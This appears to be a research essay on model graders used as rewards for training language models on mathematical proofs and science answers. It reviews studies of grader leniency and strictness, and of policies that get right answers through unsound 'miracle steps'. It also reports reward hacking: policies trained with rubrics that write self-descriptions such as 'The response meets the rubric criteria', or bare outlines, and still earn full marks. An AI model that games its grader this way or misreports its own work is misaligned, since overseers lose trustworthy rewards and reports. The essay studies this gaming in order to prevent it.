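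$$(1-q)\,g - q\,d = 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad d = g\,\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

Setting $g=1$ and $q=(m-1)/m$ gives the multiple-choice rule. A test-setter knows $m$, but $q$ depends on the problem and on how the policy words its claim. In the competition example, a successful bluff scored 7 and an admission 2, so $g$ is 5. At a detection rate of 80 per cent, the deduction has to be 1.25 marks. If the policy finds wording that lowers the rate to 40 per cent, the deduction has to be 7.5 marks.

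Because the deduction is so large, a sound proof that the grader mistakes for a bluff falls from 7 marks to −5.5, a loss of 12.5. If this happens to one sound proof in ten, sound proofs lose 1.25 marks on average.

### Model graders in two university courses

How often a model grader raises false alarms depends on what human graders would have accepted. Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *When LLMs Help*, measured this in an undergraduate course on economics and computing. A graduate teaching assistant, an undergraduate assistant and a model grader each marked the same 30 submissions to a hard proof question with five parts that built on one another. The model grader was two copies of OpenAI's o3-mini, with a third copy choosing between their marks. Two markers counted as agreeing if they chose the same band of the marking scheme.

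| Markers compared | Solution quality, all parts | Solution quality, last part | Writing quality, all parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate and undergraduate | 86.67% | 93.33% | 95.33% |
| Graduate and model | 67.33% | 33.33% | 82.00% |
| Undergraduate and model | 62.67% | 33.33% | 78.67% |

When the assistants disagreed with each other, one of them had often missed an error. Disagreements between the model and the assistants often arose because the model treated a real mistake more severely than they did. The model also marked students down for omitting steps that the course allowed them to skip. It sometimes penalized a solution for differing from the instructor's, although its prompt said in capital letters that the two did not have to match.

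The prompt largely explains the trouble with skipped steps. It contained the problem, the marking scheme, the instructor's solution and the student's answer. A sample scheme from the course gives full marks for "an appropriate level of detail" without defining the phrase. The assistants knew the course and what it let students omit, but the prompt described the course to the model only as proof-based and about economics and computing.

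o3-mini is an old model by now, but newer ones have also been too strict. Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, had six models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, mark 28 discrete mathematics exams with seven questions each. Their baseline policy, meaning a set of marking instructions, demanded explicit evidence and complete justification. It gave lower marks than the human graders for partly correct reasoning, so they added a liberal policy that credited valid ideas despite imperfect notation or presentation.

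The liberal instructions brought all six models closer to the human marks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average error on the exam total fell from 12.66 points to 8.00, but the correlation between its totals and the human totals also fell, from 0.58 to 0.34. GRPO depends on how attempts rank, so the correlation matters more here than the average error.

With only 28 exams, a fall of that size could be chance, and GRPO compares attempts at a single problem rather than exam totals. Results on single questions were mixed, with Gemini's correlation rising from 0.24 to 0.77 on the first question and falling from 0.42 to 0.08 on the last. More lenient instructions can evidently bring a grader's average mark closer to the human average without making the grader any better at identifying the best answer.

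Both studies found model graders too strict, whereas those in QEDBENCH were too lenient on university proofs. The same model could well be too strict about skipped steps and too lenient about false claims, because it is easier to notice that a step is missing than to work out that a plausible claim is false.

### What to tell the grader about the reader

A marking guide from UMass Lowell (2021) describes one level of proof as having "few jumps in reasoning". An experienced lecturer can apply this because they have particular students in mind. A model grader needs a description of the reader, starting with what that reader already knows. Hanna and Larvor mention a published proof that consists only of the words "diagram chase". This omission is acceptable for a reader trained in the subject, but a first-year student would learn nothing from the proof.

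The grader also needs instructions on what the problem is meant to test, because a step can be routine for the reader and still be the point of the exercise. For the proof about $n^3-n$ in a first number theory course, the instructions might allow students to state without proof that one of two consecutive integers is even, but require a reason for divisibility by 3. The proof's purpose also matters. Davies and colleagues cite earlier work in which mathematicians were less tolerant of a gap in a proof that had to establish a new result than in one that appeared in an expository journal.

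Mahinpei and colleagues recommend writing down a course's conventions about skipped steps so that staff can edit them. A marked example may not be an adequate substitute. In their preliminary tests on two long-answer problems, giving the grader a marked example reduced agreement on solution quality from 35 to 13 per cent, though the margins of error were wide. Agreement was 40 per cent when they added the instructor's solution.

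A grader given a description of the reader should still not guess what the author meant. Sapkota and Murshed tell the grader not to infer reasoning that isn't present, and recommend that it give credit only where it can point to a supporting passage in the answer. In training, the description of the reader must also stay the same for every attempt at a problem. Otherwise one attempt can score higher than another only because the grader assumed a more advanced reader.

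## Training on final answers alone

A developer can avoid having to describe a reader by rewarding only the final answer. An outcome reward gives 1 if the answer matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't, so nobody has to decide how much a solution may leave out.

When only the final answer is graded, a policy receives the same reward whether it derives the answer, recalls it or guesses it. Training will therefore favour a shortcut that reaches the right answer more often than a derivation does. Suppose that on a hard problem the policy's derivations reach the right answer 20 per cent of the time, because the calculation is long and easy to get wrong. Writing a few lines of loosely related algebra and then a recalled answer gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time. The shortcut receives twice as much reward on average, so the policy learns to derive less often.

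### Right answers from unsound reasoning

In *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Yuan, Mang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with an outcome reward on about 9,000 problems. They then collected 680 of its solutions, four to each of 170 questions from MATH500, OlympiadBench and two American school contests, the AMC and the AIME. Four annotators, all PhD students, looked for solutions that reached the right answer by unsound reasoning and sorted 131 of these into six types.

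| Type | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | 34 | Divides by $x$ without checking that $x$ isn't 0, though the solution turns out to be $x=2$ |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Gets a probability of 9/20 instead of 7/22, but the question asks for numerator plus denominator, which is 29 either way |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | 21 | Sees that $n^2+n$ is even for $n=1,2,3$ and concludes that it always is |
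| Miracle steps | 21 | Solves a wrong equation to get $x=-827$, then writes the correct $x=73$ on the next line |
| Unverified assumptions | 18 | Assumes that the triangle with the largest area is equilateral, which happens to be true |
| Irrelevant errors | 15 | Gets $x=-5$ instead of 5, but the question asks for $\lvert x\rvert$ |

Numerical coincidences and irrelevant errors involve false steps. The other four types, which account for 94 of the 131 cases, mostly involve unjustified steps. The most common type is the most debatable, since some lecturers would let a student divide by $x$ without comment if $x$ obviously couldn't be 0.

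One of the coincidences involves a process that reflects a point in the $x$-axis, moves it up by 2 and reflects it in the $y$-axis. After six rounds the point is at $(-7,-1)$, and the solver has to find where it started. The model mistook each of the three moves for a whole round, so it undid only two rounds instead of six. It still got the right answer, $(-7,-1)$, because every two rounds bring a point back to where it was. Its solution didn't mention this, but an outcome reward would give it full marks.

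Stronger models made similar errors. Yuan and colleagues gave four leading models of 2025 a set of 32 questions on which every right answer they had checked from the small model had unsound reasoning. Annotators found unsound reasoning in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25, and the rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet were in between. The rates would presumably be lower on ordinary questions. o4-mini wrote so tersely that the annotators sometimes couldn't tell whether its method was valid.

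### Miracle steps and the test for recall

A miracle step is a jump to a correct expression that nothing earlier in the solution supports. One problem was to find all pairs of functions $f$ and $g$ on the positive integers that satisfy a complicated equation. The model tried two simple pairs, which both failed, and then tried $f(n)=n$ and $g(n)=1$, the only solution, without indicating where the idea came from. It checked this pair only at $n=1$ and presented it as correct. Guessing the pair would have been fine if the model had then proved the answer.

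To test whether the model could produce such answers without any reasoning, Yuan and colleagues made it give only a final answer and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 33 to 73 per cent of questions, depending on the question set. On an AIME question, 64 different random guesses would include the right answer about 6 per cent of the time. The model's 64 answers included the right one for 83 per cent of questions whose solutions had miracle steps, compared with 63 per cent of those whose solutions were unsound in other ways.

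One explanation is that the model saw the answers in its original training data and jumps to them when a derivation fails. But the test shows only that the model could produce the answer without written working, not that it did so in a particular solution. Some answers may also be easier to estimate, which would make both correct answers without working and miracle steps more common on the same questions. Yuan and colleagues doubt that easy questions or lucky guesses explain much, because the model solved fewer than 20 per cent of the competition problems in one attempt even with working, and many of the answers were hard to guess. They still describe the link between memory and miracle steps as correlational.

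Their evidence could easily reflect estimation instead of memory. For a question whose answer was 540, the candidates included 600, 768, 900 and 1200, which look at least as much like rough calculations as like memorised answers. The sample may also be small. If the test used the 21 miracle steps that the annotators found, a difference of 20 percentage points is about four solutions. Repeating the test on problems written after the model's training data was collected would help, because the model couldn't have memorised those answers. The source of the answer hardly matters for training, though, because an outcome reward reinforces the miracle step either way.

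### A rubric for each problem

As a remedy, Yuan and colleagues replaced the answer check with a model grader that reads the whole solution and scores it from 0 to 10 using a rubric, a marking scheme written for that problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics, under instructions to accept any valid method and to reward specific actions rather than vague qualities like "rigor". The instructions included a sample rubric for proving that four points form a square. It gives 1 point for stating a strategy, 6 for calculating the necessary properties, and the last 3 for citing a theorem that connects those properties to squares, stating the conclusion and leaving no logical gaps.

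Gemini then scored a large set of solutions, and Yuan and colleagues trained a second copy of the small model to predict those scores. This copy became the grader, and the policy's reward was the grader's score divided by 10. A solution that used to get the full reward despite a miracle step would now lose the points for the missing calculation.

The grader was useful but far from reliable. Of the solutions it scored 0, 98.2 per cent were unsound. But 17.6 per cent of the solutions it scored 10 were also unsound, so a policy could still get full marks for some unsound work.

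In the main test, each policy had 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 questions in the 2024 AIME. A question counted as solved if at least one attempt reached the right answer and Gemini judged its reasoning sound. The policy trained on outcomes solved 26.7 per cent of the questions (about 8), and the one trained on rubrics solved 62.6 per cent (about 19).

With 1,024 attempts, the check on reasoning is essential, because random guesses from 0 to 999 would include the right answer at least once 64 per cent of the time. On final answers alone, the outcome-trained policy scored 57.9 per cent and the rubric-trained policy 83.9 per cent.

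The mix of errors also changed. Miracle steps fell by 71 per cent, from 175 to 50, and neglected preconditions fell by about half. Unverified assumptions, the type closest to asserting a lemma without proof, fell only from 213 to 167. Irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to longer solutions having more opportunities for mistakes. On the reflection problem, for example, the rubric-trained policy proved that two rounds return a point to its starting position, then made a harmless arithmetic mistake while checking its answer.

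### How far to trust the judge

Gemini wrote the rubrics, scored solutions during training and graded the final results. If it tends to overlook some kind of gap, training won't discourage that gap and the test won't count it. Yuan and colleagues therefore compared its verdicts with human ones on 859 solutions with correct answers. Gemini accepted 9 of the 304 solutions that people judged unsound (3 per cent) and rejected 93 of the 555 that people judged sound (17 per cent).

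The false alarms have little effect on the 1,024-attempt scores, because a question with several sound solutions needs only one of them to pass. False passes matter more. If Gemini passed each unsound solution independently with a probability of 3 per cent, a question with no sound solutions and 23 unsound right answers would have an even chance of counting as solved, and one with 100 would have a 95 per cent chance. The real effect is probably smaller, since many attempts repeat the same bad argument and Gemini is likely to grade them the same way, but both scores could still be too high.

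The comparison between the two policies is more reliable. The outcome-trained policy received eight of the nine false passes and the rubric-trained policy received one, although each had about 150 unsound solutions in the sample. False passes therefore probably inflated the 26.7 per cent more than the 62.6 per cent. This is reassuring, because a policy trained on Gemini's standards might have learned to write unsound solutions that Gemini passes. But only 71 of the 859 solutions were to AIME questions, and scores over 1,024 attempts depend heavily on rare successes on the hardest questions.

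The human verdicts also show a much smaller improvement in typical attempts:

| Policy's training | Right answers | Sound | Unsound | Unsound share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 403 | 251 | 152 | 38% |
| Rubric reward | 457 | 304 | 153 | 33% |

These subtotals add up to one more than the published total. Each policy made four attempts per question, apparently on the same questions, so the counts should be comparable. The rubric-trained policy produced about a fifth more sound solutions but no fewer unsound ones. The unsound share fell so little that the drop could be chance. Rubric rewards seem to have made the policy better at solving problems without making its right answers much more trustworthy.

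I would put less weight on the 71 per cent fall in miracle steps.

The fall depends on how Gemini sorted unsound solutions into the six types, but the comparison with human verdicts checked only whether a solution was sound. The counts also leave out every solution that Gemini gave a perfect rubric score. Yuan and colleagues excluded these because, they argue, a rubric reward can't correct errors that the rubric doesn't penalise. But unsound work with a perfect score is what a policy would produce if it had learned to game the rubric, as policies have done in other training runs.

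The experiment also doesn't establish that the rubrics themselves caused the improvement. Gemini is much stronger than the model being trained, and its judgement might have helped as much without rubrics. Yuan and colleagues didn't test this because having Gemini score every step directly would take about 200 calls per problem instead of one.

### Olympiad proofs since 2025

A policy can remember or guess the answers to all of these questions, whereas marks in a proof contest depend on the argument. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave 11 reasoning models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a contest for school students marked out of 42. Two experienced olympiad contestants marked the proofs for each problem. The best model, a version of DeepSeek-R1 released two months after the contest, averaged 12.6 marks, or 30 per cent. Seven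 of the 11 scored below 5 per cent.

Some of the faults looked like products of answer-based training, which teaches models to put the final answer in a box where a program can find it. On one problem, the model QwQ correctly deduced that all even numbers met the condition, then boxed only the number 2. Other models checked a few small cases and asserted the general pattern, and o3-mini often called essential steps "trivial". The models claimed to have solved the problem in all but two attempts, in which o3 conceded that it couldn't produce a rigorous solution.

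The boxing almost certainly comes from answer-based training. The cause of the other faults is less clear, because Petrov and colleagues had no versions of the same models trained on proofs to compare them with. A model that can't find a proof may also write a bad one however its developers trained it.

Models improved quickly after that. In July 2025 the IMO's president told reporters that markers had found Google DeepMind's gold-medal solutions clear, precise and mostly easy to follow, according to The Independent. Enterprise DNA reports that GPT-5.4 scored 95 per cent on the 2026 USAMO, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 47 per cent. At that year's IMO, Huawei's system matched RedNote's perfect score, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей* (2026). It is unclear from the scores alone how much of this progress came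 from rewarding proofs instead of answers.

A jury of three models marked the 2026 USAMO proofs. Such a jury would have been a poor choice a year earlier. Petrov and colleagues had also asked three models to mark the 2025 proofs, giving each a marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of marking. o3-mini gave its own proofs an average of 19.5 out of 42, while the human markers gave them 0.9. o4-mini was closer to the human marks overall, but it gave o1-pro's proofs an average of 12.8, while the human markers gave them 1.2.

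## Model graders that overlook missing steps

The model graders that Petrov and colleagues tried on the 2025 USAMO gave far too many marks, but marks alone don't show which faults a grader overlooked. An experimenter can find out by removing one step from a correct solution and asking the grader whether it still works.

### Deleting a step from a correct solution

Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, asked four small models to decide whether the answer followed in solutions to problems from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. Some solutions were intact, some lacked a required calculation, and some contained an invented supporting fact.

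| Grader | Rejected intact solutions | Rejected solutions with a deleted step | Rejected solutions with an invented fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 3.3% | 22.0% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 2.0% | 4.7% | 29.3% |

The graders passed between 78 and 99 per cent of the solutions with a deleted step. The result for Qwen2.5-3B means little, because the model answered "VALID" to 148 of 150 items. The result for Gemma-4-26B is more informative, because the model didn't pass everything. It rejected 29 per cent of the solutions with invented facts, but deleting steps hardly changed its verdicts. Madiraju had predicted the opposite, that graders would be more lenient towards invented support than towards gaps.

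Madiraju points out that the graders had to say whether the answer followed, not whether the solution showed every step. Suppose a baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 30. A full solution calculates 4 × 12 = 48 and then 48 − 30 = 18. Without the first calculation, the solution is only 48 − 30 = 18, but any reader can see where the 48 came from. Most people would call this a permissible omission, and a grader that passes it has arguably made no mistake. The pass rates measure how little the graders react to missing steps, not whether they accept invalid reasoning. Madiraju says the experiment still needs an instruction that every step must appear, and solutions with plain arithmetic errors to check that the smaller graders reject anything at all.

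The missing instruction may also explain why these graders objected much less to skipped steps than o3-mini did in the economics and computing course. In that course, o3-mini had the instructor's solution for comparison and a marking scheme that mentioned detail, while Madiraju's graders had neither.

If a developer used Madiraju's question as a training reward, the policy would have almost no incentive to keep the calculation. Deducting marks for gaps wouldn't help much. At Gemma-4-E2B's detection rate of 22 per cent, a bluff that gains 5 marks when missed would still raise the expected score on a seven-mark problem unless the deduction was almost 18 marks.

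### A rule that the grader supplies

In formal logic, a program can settle whether a step follows, which leaves less room to argue about what the reader could fill in. In *LogicGraph*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated 900 logic puzzles in ordinary English from formal skeletons. Models had to prove a conclusion and list the facts and rules that each step used. Another model translated each step into formal notation, and the automatic theorem prover Prover9 checked it.

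One puzzle has a rule, Rule 5, that if the conditions labelled Operational and Dispensers both hold, then Controlled holds too. The model QwQ-32B cited the two conditions and concluded Controlled, but it left out Rule 5. Nothing else it cited connects the conditions to the conclusion:

$$\text{Operational} \wedge \text{Dispensers} \nvdash \text{Controlled}$$

The model graders accepted the step that Prover9 rejected. Wu and colleagues think the graders filled the gap themselves. In their view, a grader judges a step by whether its conclusion is plausible, and may reconstruct the missing rule from the rest of the puzzle or from background knowledge.

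This is a single, mild case. Rule 5 was one of the puzzle's premises, so the error was closer to a missing citation than a missing reason, and a human marker might well have accepted the solution. The example doesn't show that the graders would also have filled in a rule that the puzzle never gave. But if a grader treats an unproved lemma in the same way, it will accept the lemma because it can recognize that the lemma is true or work out a proof, and the policy will be rewarded for reasoning that the grader supplied.

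Model graders also made the opposite mistake on the same puzzle, rejecting valid steps. One solution included the argument that at least one of two conditions held and either ruled out infection, so there was no infection. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp rejected this valid argument, apparently because the step combined several operations.

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's verdicts on whether whole proofs were valid matched those of human annotators 71 per cent of the time, even with a reference. When the model only translated the steps and Prover9 judged them, agreement rose to 95 per cent without a reference. The model could evidently translate the steps well enough, so most of its errors came from judging them. However, olympiad proofs are much harder to translate than puzzles built from formal rules.

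### Why a gap is harder to find than an error

A grader can quote and test a false step, such as "one of $n-1$ and $n+1$ is divisible by 3", but to find a missing step it has to work out what the proof needed at that point and then notice that the proof doesn't contain it. Madiraju makes the same distinction and suggests that the abilities to find these two kinds of error improve at different rates as models grow.

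The best measurement of the difference between how well model graders catch omissions and how well they catch other errors comes from medicine. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied notes that AI systems write from recorded consultations. They took correct notes and either removed one fact established in the transcript (293 cases) or added or altered something (202 cases). Eight versions of a model grader then assessed each flawed note and its correct version. Counting ties as half, the graders ranked the flawed note lower in 79 to 94 per cent of pairs when content had been added or altered, but in only 50 to 63 per cent when a fact had been removed, where chance is 50 per cent. Most of these graders had to answer without reasoning first, so the figures may understate what models can do.

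Fox and colleagues connect their result to AbsenceBench, a 2025 test in which models compare an original document with an edited copy. Models found most insertions but did far worse on deletions. The proposed explanation is that language models use attention to relate pieces of text to each other, and a gap contains no text to relate. Marking where text had been removed restored much of the lost performance. A proof grader can't use this fix, because whoever placed the markers would already have to know where the gaps were.

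An unjustified step differs from a complete deletion because it omits the reason but keeps the claim, as when a policy writes "it is clearly divisible by 3." The medical results suggest that the remaining claim could make the gap harder to find, although it should also help by giving the grader a specific statement to check for support. The best of the eight graders ranked the flawed note lower in 69 per cent of pairs when a fact was missing entirely, but in only 53 per cent when the note still restated the fact elsewhere. In one note, the examination findings omitted a critical sign that the doctor's overall impression still relied on, and no automated check in the study flagged the omission.

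Another of Madiraju's experiments gives a possible reason. A model read an arithmetic problem that mentioned no prices, followed by the question "Given that Jones was born in Ohio, what is the total in dollars?" It replied that the problem contained no financial information. When the question instead began "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", the model multiplied 14 by 3 and answered $42, without noting that the price was not in the problem. Across four models, adding usable information of this kind lowered the rate of "unanswerable" responses by 8 to 30 percentage points.

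Accepting a price from the person asking is reasonable, as Madiraju acknowledges, and nobody had told the models to reject it. But whoever writes a proof must justify its lemmas. A grader that reads proofs the way these models read questions would check that the steps after a lemma follow, but not whether the lemma itself is justified.

### Lenient marks for university proofs

*QEDBENCH* tests model graders on proofs from ten university subjects, which are closer to what developers want to grade than school arithmetic and logic puzzles are. Five models wrote proofs for each of its 272 problems. Forty-eight specialists with doctoral-level training marked the proofs on a scale of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1, and seven model graders then marked the same proofs. A score of 0.9 counts as a pass and allows for one small oversight, such as hand-waving over a finer point.

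The specialists passed 67.7 per cent of the proofs. DeepSeek-V3 came closest, passing 72.2 per cent, but only because its errors partly cancelled. It passed 39.6 per cent of the proofs that the specialists had failed, and failed 12.3 per cent of those they had passed. Of the proofs that the specialists had failed, GPT-5.2 Pro, which matched the specialists best overall, passed 38.0 per cent and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8 per cent. These figures cover false steps as well as gaps. But the specialists passed proofs with one small unexplained point, so the graders were overlooking more than minor omissions.

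Leniency depended heavily on the subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick marked 0.36 too high on average and Qwen 2.5 Max 0.30 too high. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 marked about 0.15 too low. The specialists there accepted implicit steps in standard contour integrals, while the graders seem to have deducted marks for them. Correcting for a grader's average leniency would therefore make its marks less accurate in some subjects.

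In one of the graph theory problems, all five models left out the assumption that the graph is connected. A plane graph is a set of points joined by lines that don't cross. Its dual has one point for each region of the drawing and one line for each original line, connecting the regions on either side. The dual has as many regions as the original has points only if the original is connected. For example, two points with no line between them leave a single region, so the dual is a single point, which has one region instead of two. The specialist gave each proof 0.5, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave one of them 0.9 and praised its construction. That proof never mentioned connectedness, so a grader had no sentence about it to fault.

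Some graders gave partial credit even after identifying a fatal flaw. One analysis problem asks for a function that belongs to the space $L^p$ (roughly, the integral of its $p$-th power is finite) but to no $L^q$ with $q \neq p$. GPT-5.2 Pro wrote that the proposed function belonged to $L^q$ for every $q$ below $p$ and that the suggested repair couldn't work, but it gave the proof 0.5 for establishing part of the requirement. Gemini 3.0 Pro also gave 0.5 to a construction while citing a theorem that no such object exists. GPT-5.2 Pro gave another 0.5, for context and formatting, to a submission that contained only the problem statement and an error message.

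The testing procedure may account for part of this. The graders had to return a score with no explanation and were asked to justify it only in a follow-up prompt, so GPT-5.2 Pro may have found the flaw in the $L^p$ proof only after it had given a mark. The procedure is less of an excuse for giving half marks to an error message. A grader might be stricter if it had to list its objections before marking, which developers can easily arrange.

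Giving half marks to a fatally flawed proof would do the most damage in training on problems the policy can't yet solve, because GRPO strongly reinforces whichever failed attempt scores higher than the others.

### Planted faults in olympiad solutions

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) produced 48 solutions by introducing faults into copies of reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USAMO. They chose a target mark for each copy and altered it so that it would earn about that mark under the marking scheme. Logical gaps, which include many unjustified claims, were the most common fault, with 27 of the 77 entries in their count. Another 18 were misapplied theorems, including lemmas used without the conditions they need, and 6 were incomplete justifications.

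They measured agreement by quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large differences in marks more than small ones:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}$$

Here $D_{\text{observed}}$ is the average squared difference between the two markers' marks for the same proof, and $D_{\text{chance}}$ is what that average would be if each marker gave the same marks but assigned them to proofs at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Because the differences are squared, giving 7 to a proof worth 3 counts 16 times as much as giving it 4.

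Two human experts reached a kappa of 0.76. They gave the same mark 58 per cent of the time and came within one mark of each other 85 per cent of the time. Ospanov and colleagues take 0.70 from educational testing as the lowest acceptable agreement for automatic scoring. None of the 14 models in the main comparison reached 0.70 with the reference solution and marking scheme, and the highest kappa without them was 0.53. With only 48 solutions, the gap between the best models and the experts could be partly due to chance. The drop to 0.53 is more worrying for anyone who wants to train on problems that have no reference solution.

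Most models marked too high even with the reference solution available, which should have made the planted faults easy to find because the altered copy was made from it. On average, GPT-5's marks were about 1.0 too high and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's about 1.4 too high, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's were 0.6 too low. In AbsenceBench, too, models missed omissions even when they had the original alongside the edited copy.

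Ospanov and colleagues improved some models' grading with a method called MABGrader, in which the model writes a case for each of the eight possible marks and then repeatedly judges how fair those cases are, returning more often to the promising ones. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's kappa rose from 0.45 to 0.63, and its average excess fell from 1.4 marks to 0.3. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, already the best of the four models they tried this on, gained almost nothing over simpler voting. Perhaps the method helps because a model has to look for a fault to argue for a low mark. It requires a reference solution and a marking scheme.

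The newest graders in these experiments, such as GPT-5.2 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4, are weaker than the models that completed the 2026 IMO, which may well overlook fewer missing steps. But skill at writing proofs only partly predicts skill at grading them. In LogicGraph, Gemini 3 Pro found at least one valid proof for 96 per cent of the puzzles, but agreed with the human annotators on only 84 per cent of proofs when grading. A stronger model can also fill in more missing steps easily, which could make it more likely to overlook them unless it is told not to.

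### Listing the required steps first

Telling a grader to look for gaps doesn't seem to be enough. When Fox and colleagues asked for a yes-or-no verdict on both accuracy and completeness, the grader flagged about 40 per cent of the notes with an omission, but also 32 per cent of the perfect ones. Madiraju had a small model decide whether a question was answerable before responding, and its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 61 to 39 per cent.

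Changing the task did help in the medical study. The grader first listed the facts established in the transcript, then looked for each one in the note. This replaces "is anything missing?" with questions such as "does the note record the clindamycin allergy?", which the grader can answer by searching the text. An automatic prompt optimiser independently arrived at the same procedure.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Perfect notes flagged |
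|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary grader | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| List, then check each fact in a separate stage | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and check within one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The improvement is large, but most omissions still went undetected. The single-prompt version also needed a large allowance for reasoning. The quality of the list also matters. A cruder version that listed about 62 facts per consultation flagged 98.7 per cent of perfect notes, because no real note records that much.

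For proofs, it isn't obvious where the list should come from. The separate-stage version compiled its list from the transcript before seeing the note, so a gap in the note couldn't carry over into the list. A proof has no transcript, and the nearest equivalent is a reference solution. But a valid proof by another route won't contain the same steps, so the grader would wrongly report missing steps. ProofAutoGrader made this kind of mistake when it gave 0 to the geometry proof that deserved 6.

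Alternatively, the grader could list every claim that the proof itself makes and look for the reason given for each. This would expose the unsupported claim "clearly divisible by 3". It should also expose a faulty solution in LogicGraph. There, the model Qwen3-235B-A22B stated that a research team did its fieldwork in spring or summer, cited a rule that summer fieldwork completes the study, and concluded that the team completed the study. The grader would find no reason that covers the spring case. The method would be less useful for catching the missing assumption in the graph theory problem, because no claim on the list would mention connectedness.

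## Model graders that credit claims of completeness

A policy can also hide a gap by claiming that its argument is complete. In some training runs, model graders have given full marks to answers that described a derivation without carrying it out. The best-documented cases come from science questions rather than proofs, but many of those questions ask for a derivation.

### A perfect score for a missing derivation

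Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, trained small language models on science questions that each had their own rubric. A model grader, Qwen3-32B, returned only true or false for each criterion. The reward was the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight.

One question asked for the partition function (a sum over a system's possible states) of a system whose parts must keep a minimum distance from one another, and for the resulting Boltzmann distribution, which gives the probability of each state. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, one policy answered with a description of an answer. The description listed a combinatorial count, the partition function and a derivation of the distribution, in that order. It also described the answer as factual, clearly labelled and at least 7,000 words long, and ended with "The response meets the rubric criteria." The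 grader gave this a score of 1.000. The claim about length was almost certainly false, because the grader could take in only 8,192 tokens and 7,000 words usually come to more than that.

A second policy, with different prior training, wrote the partition function as an explicit sum, restricted it to arrangements that respect the minimum distance, and gave the formula for the probabilities. Its answer scored 0.648. If the two answers had been in the same GRPO group, training would have favoured the one without the formulas.

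To find out how common this was, Wang, Shi and colleagues searched the answers for phrases that mentioned the rubric or said the answer was correct. They then had the same grader mark the flagged answers again, with an added instruction to give no credit for such claims alone.

| Policy's earlier training | Answers flagged | Original score | Score after regrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied a larger model's answers | 75.2% | 0.830 | 0.404 |
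| Distilled from the larger model | 1.7% | 0.894 | 0.889 |

The fall from 0.830 to 0.404 comes entirely from the flagged answers, which lost about 0.57 each on average. The small fall in the second row is weaker evidence than it looks. Regrading 1.7 per cent of the answers can't lower the average by more than 0.017, even if the phrase search missed faulty answers among the other 98 per cent, so the 0.889 is only as reliable as that search.

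By step 600, all eight answers had full marks in 41.2 per cent of the first policy's groups. Every advantage from the rubric was zero in those groups, so the reward could no longer do much to correct the policy.

### Where the habit came from

Both policies trained against the same grader, so its weakness can't be the whole explanation. The first policy had learned by copying complete answers from a larger model, which was given the rubric and told to maximise its score without mentioning the rubric. Wang, Shi and colleagues suspect that some of those answers described themselves as complete, that the policy learned to do the same, and that the grader then rewarded it. The second policy wrote its own answers, and distillation moved its next-token probabilities towards the larger model's, so it never had a complete answer to copy. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it, for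 example by removing the self-descriptions from the copied answers.

They also tried a gentler instruction that only asked the larger model to write a complete answer. The policy that copied those answers learned to write outlines. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it told the reader to "provide a quantitative example" and to discuss the effect on performance, but did neither itself. The grader gave this answer 30 out of 30. By step 896, 42.6 per cent of this policy's answers had at least five bullet points that began with words like "Discuss" or "Provide". Some of those may have been legitimate advice, but regrading still cut the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. The equivalent in a proof would be to write "prove the lemma by induction, then apply it to each case" without doing the induction.

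Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict which pattern a policy will learn first by multiplying how often the policy produces each pattern by how often the grader accepts it. Training can reinforce a pattern only if both happen. Suppose each training step has 256 attempts. A phrase that appears in 2 per cent of them, and that the grader wrongly accepts 60 per cent of the time, earns about three undeserved rewards per step. A phrase that appears in 0.2 per cent, and that the grader wrongly accepts 95 per cent of the time, earns about one every two steps. The policy will therefore probably settle on the first phrase, even though the grader accepts it less often. In the 12 main runs where a policy exploited the grader, the first pattern to take over always had the highest product, but it had the highest acceptance rate in only six. These runs used mathematics problems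 with numerical answers, and Lyu and colleagues had planted the patterns in the policy beforehand.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where a trick the grader accepts is often the only attempt in its group that scores. Proof training spends much of its time on such problems.

### Making the grader quote the answer

The regrading prompt also required the grader to quote the passage that met each criterion. Wang, Shi and colleagues then removed credit if the passage was missing, was only a heading, or asked for an answer without giving one. These checks lowered the score only from 0.422 to 0.404, after regrading had already lowered it from 0.830. Because the regrading prompt included both the quotation requirement and the instruction about unsupported claims, the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

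The stricter grader worked on answers that a policy had written for the lenient grader, but nobody in this experiment trained a policy against the stricter one. A policy trained that way might learn to write passages that are easy to quote.

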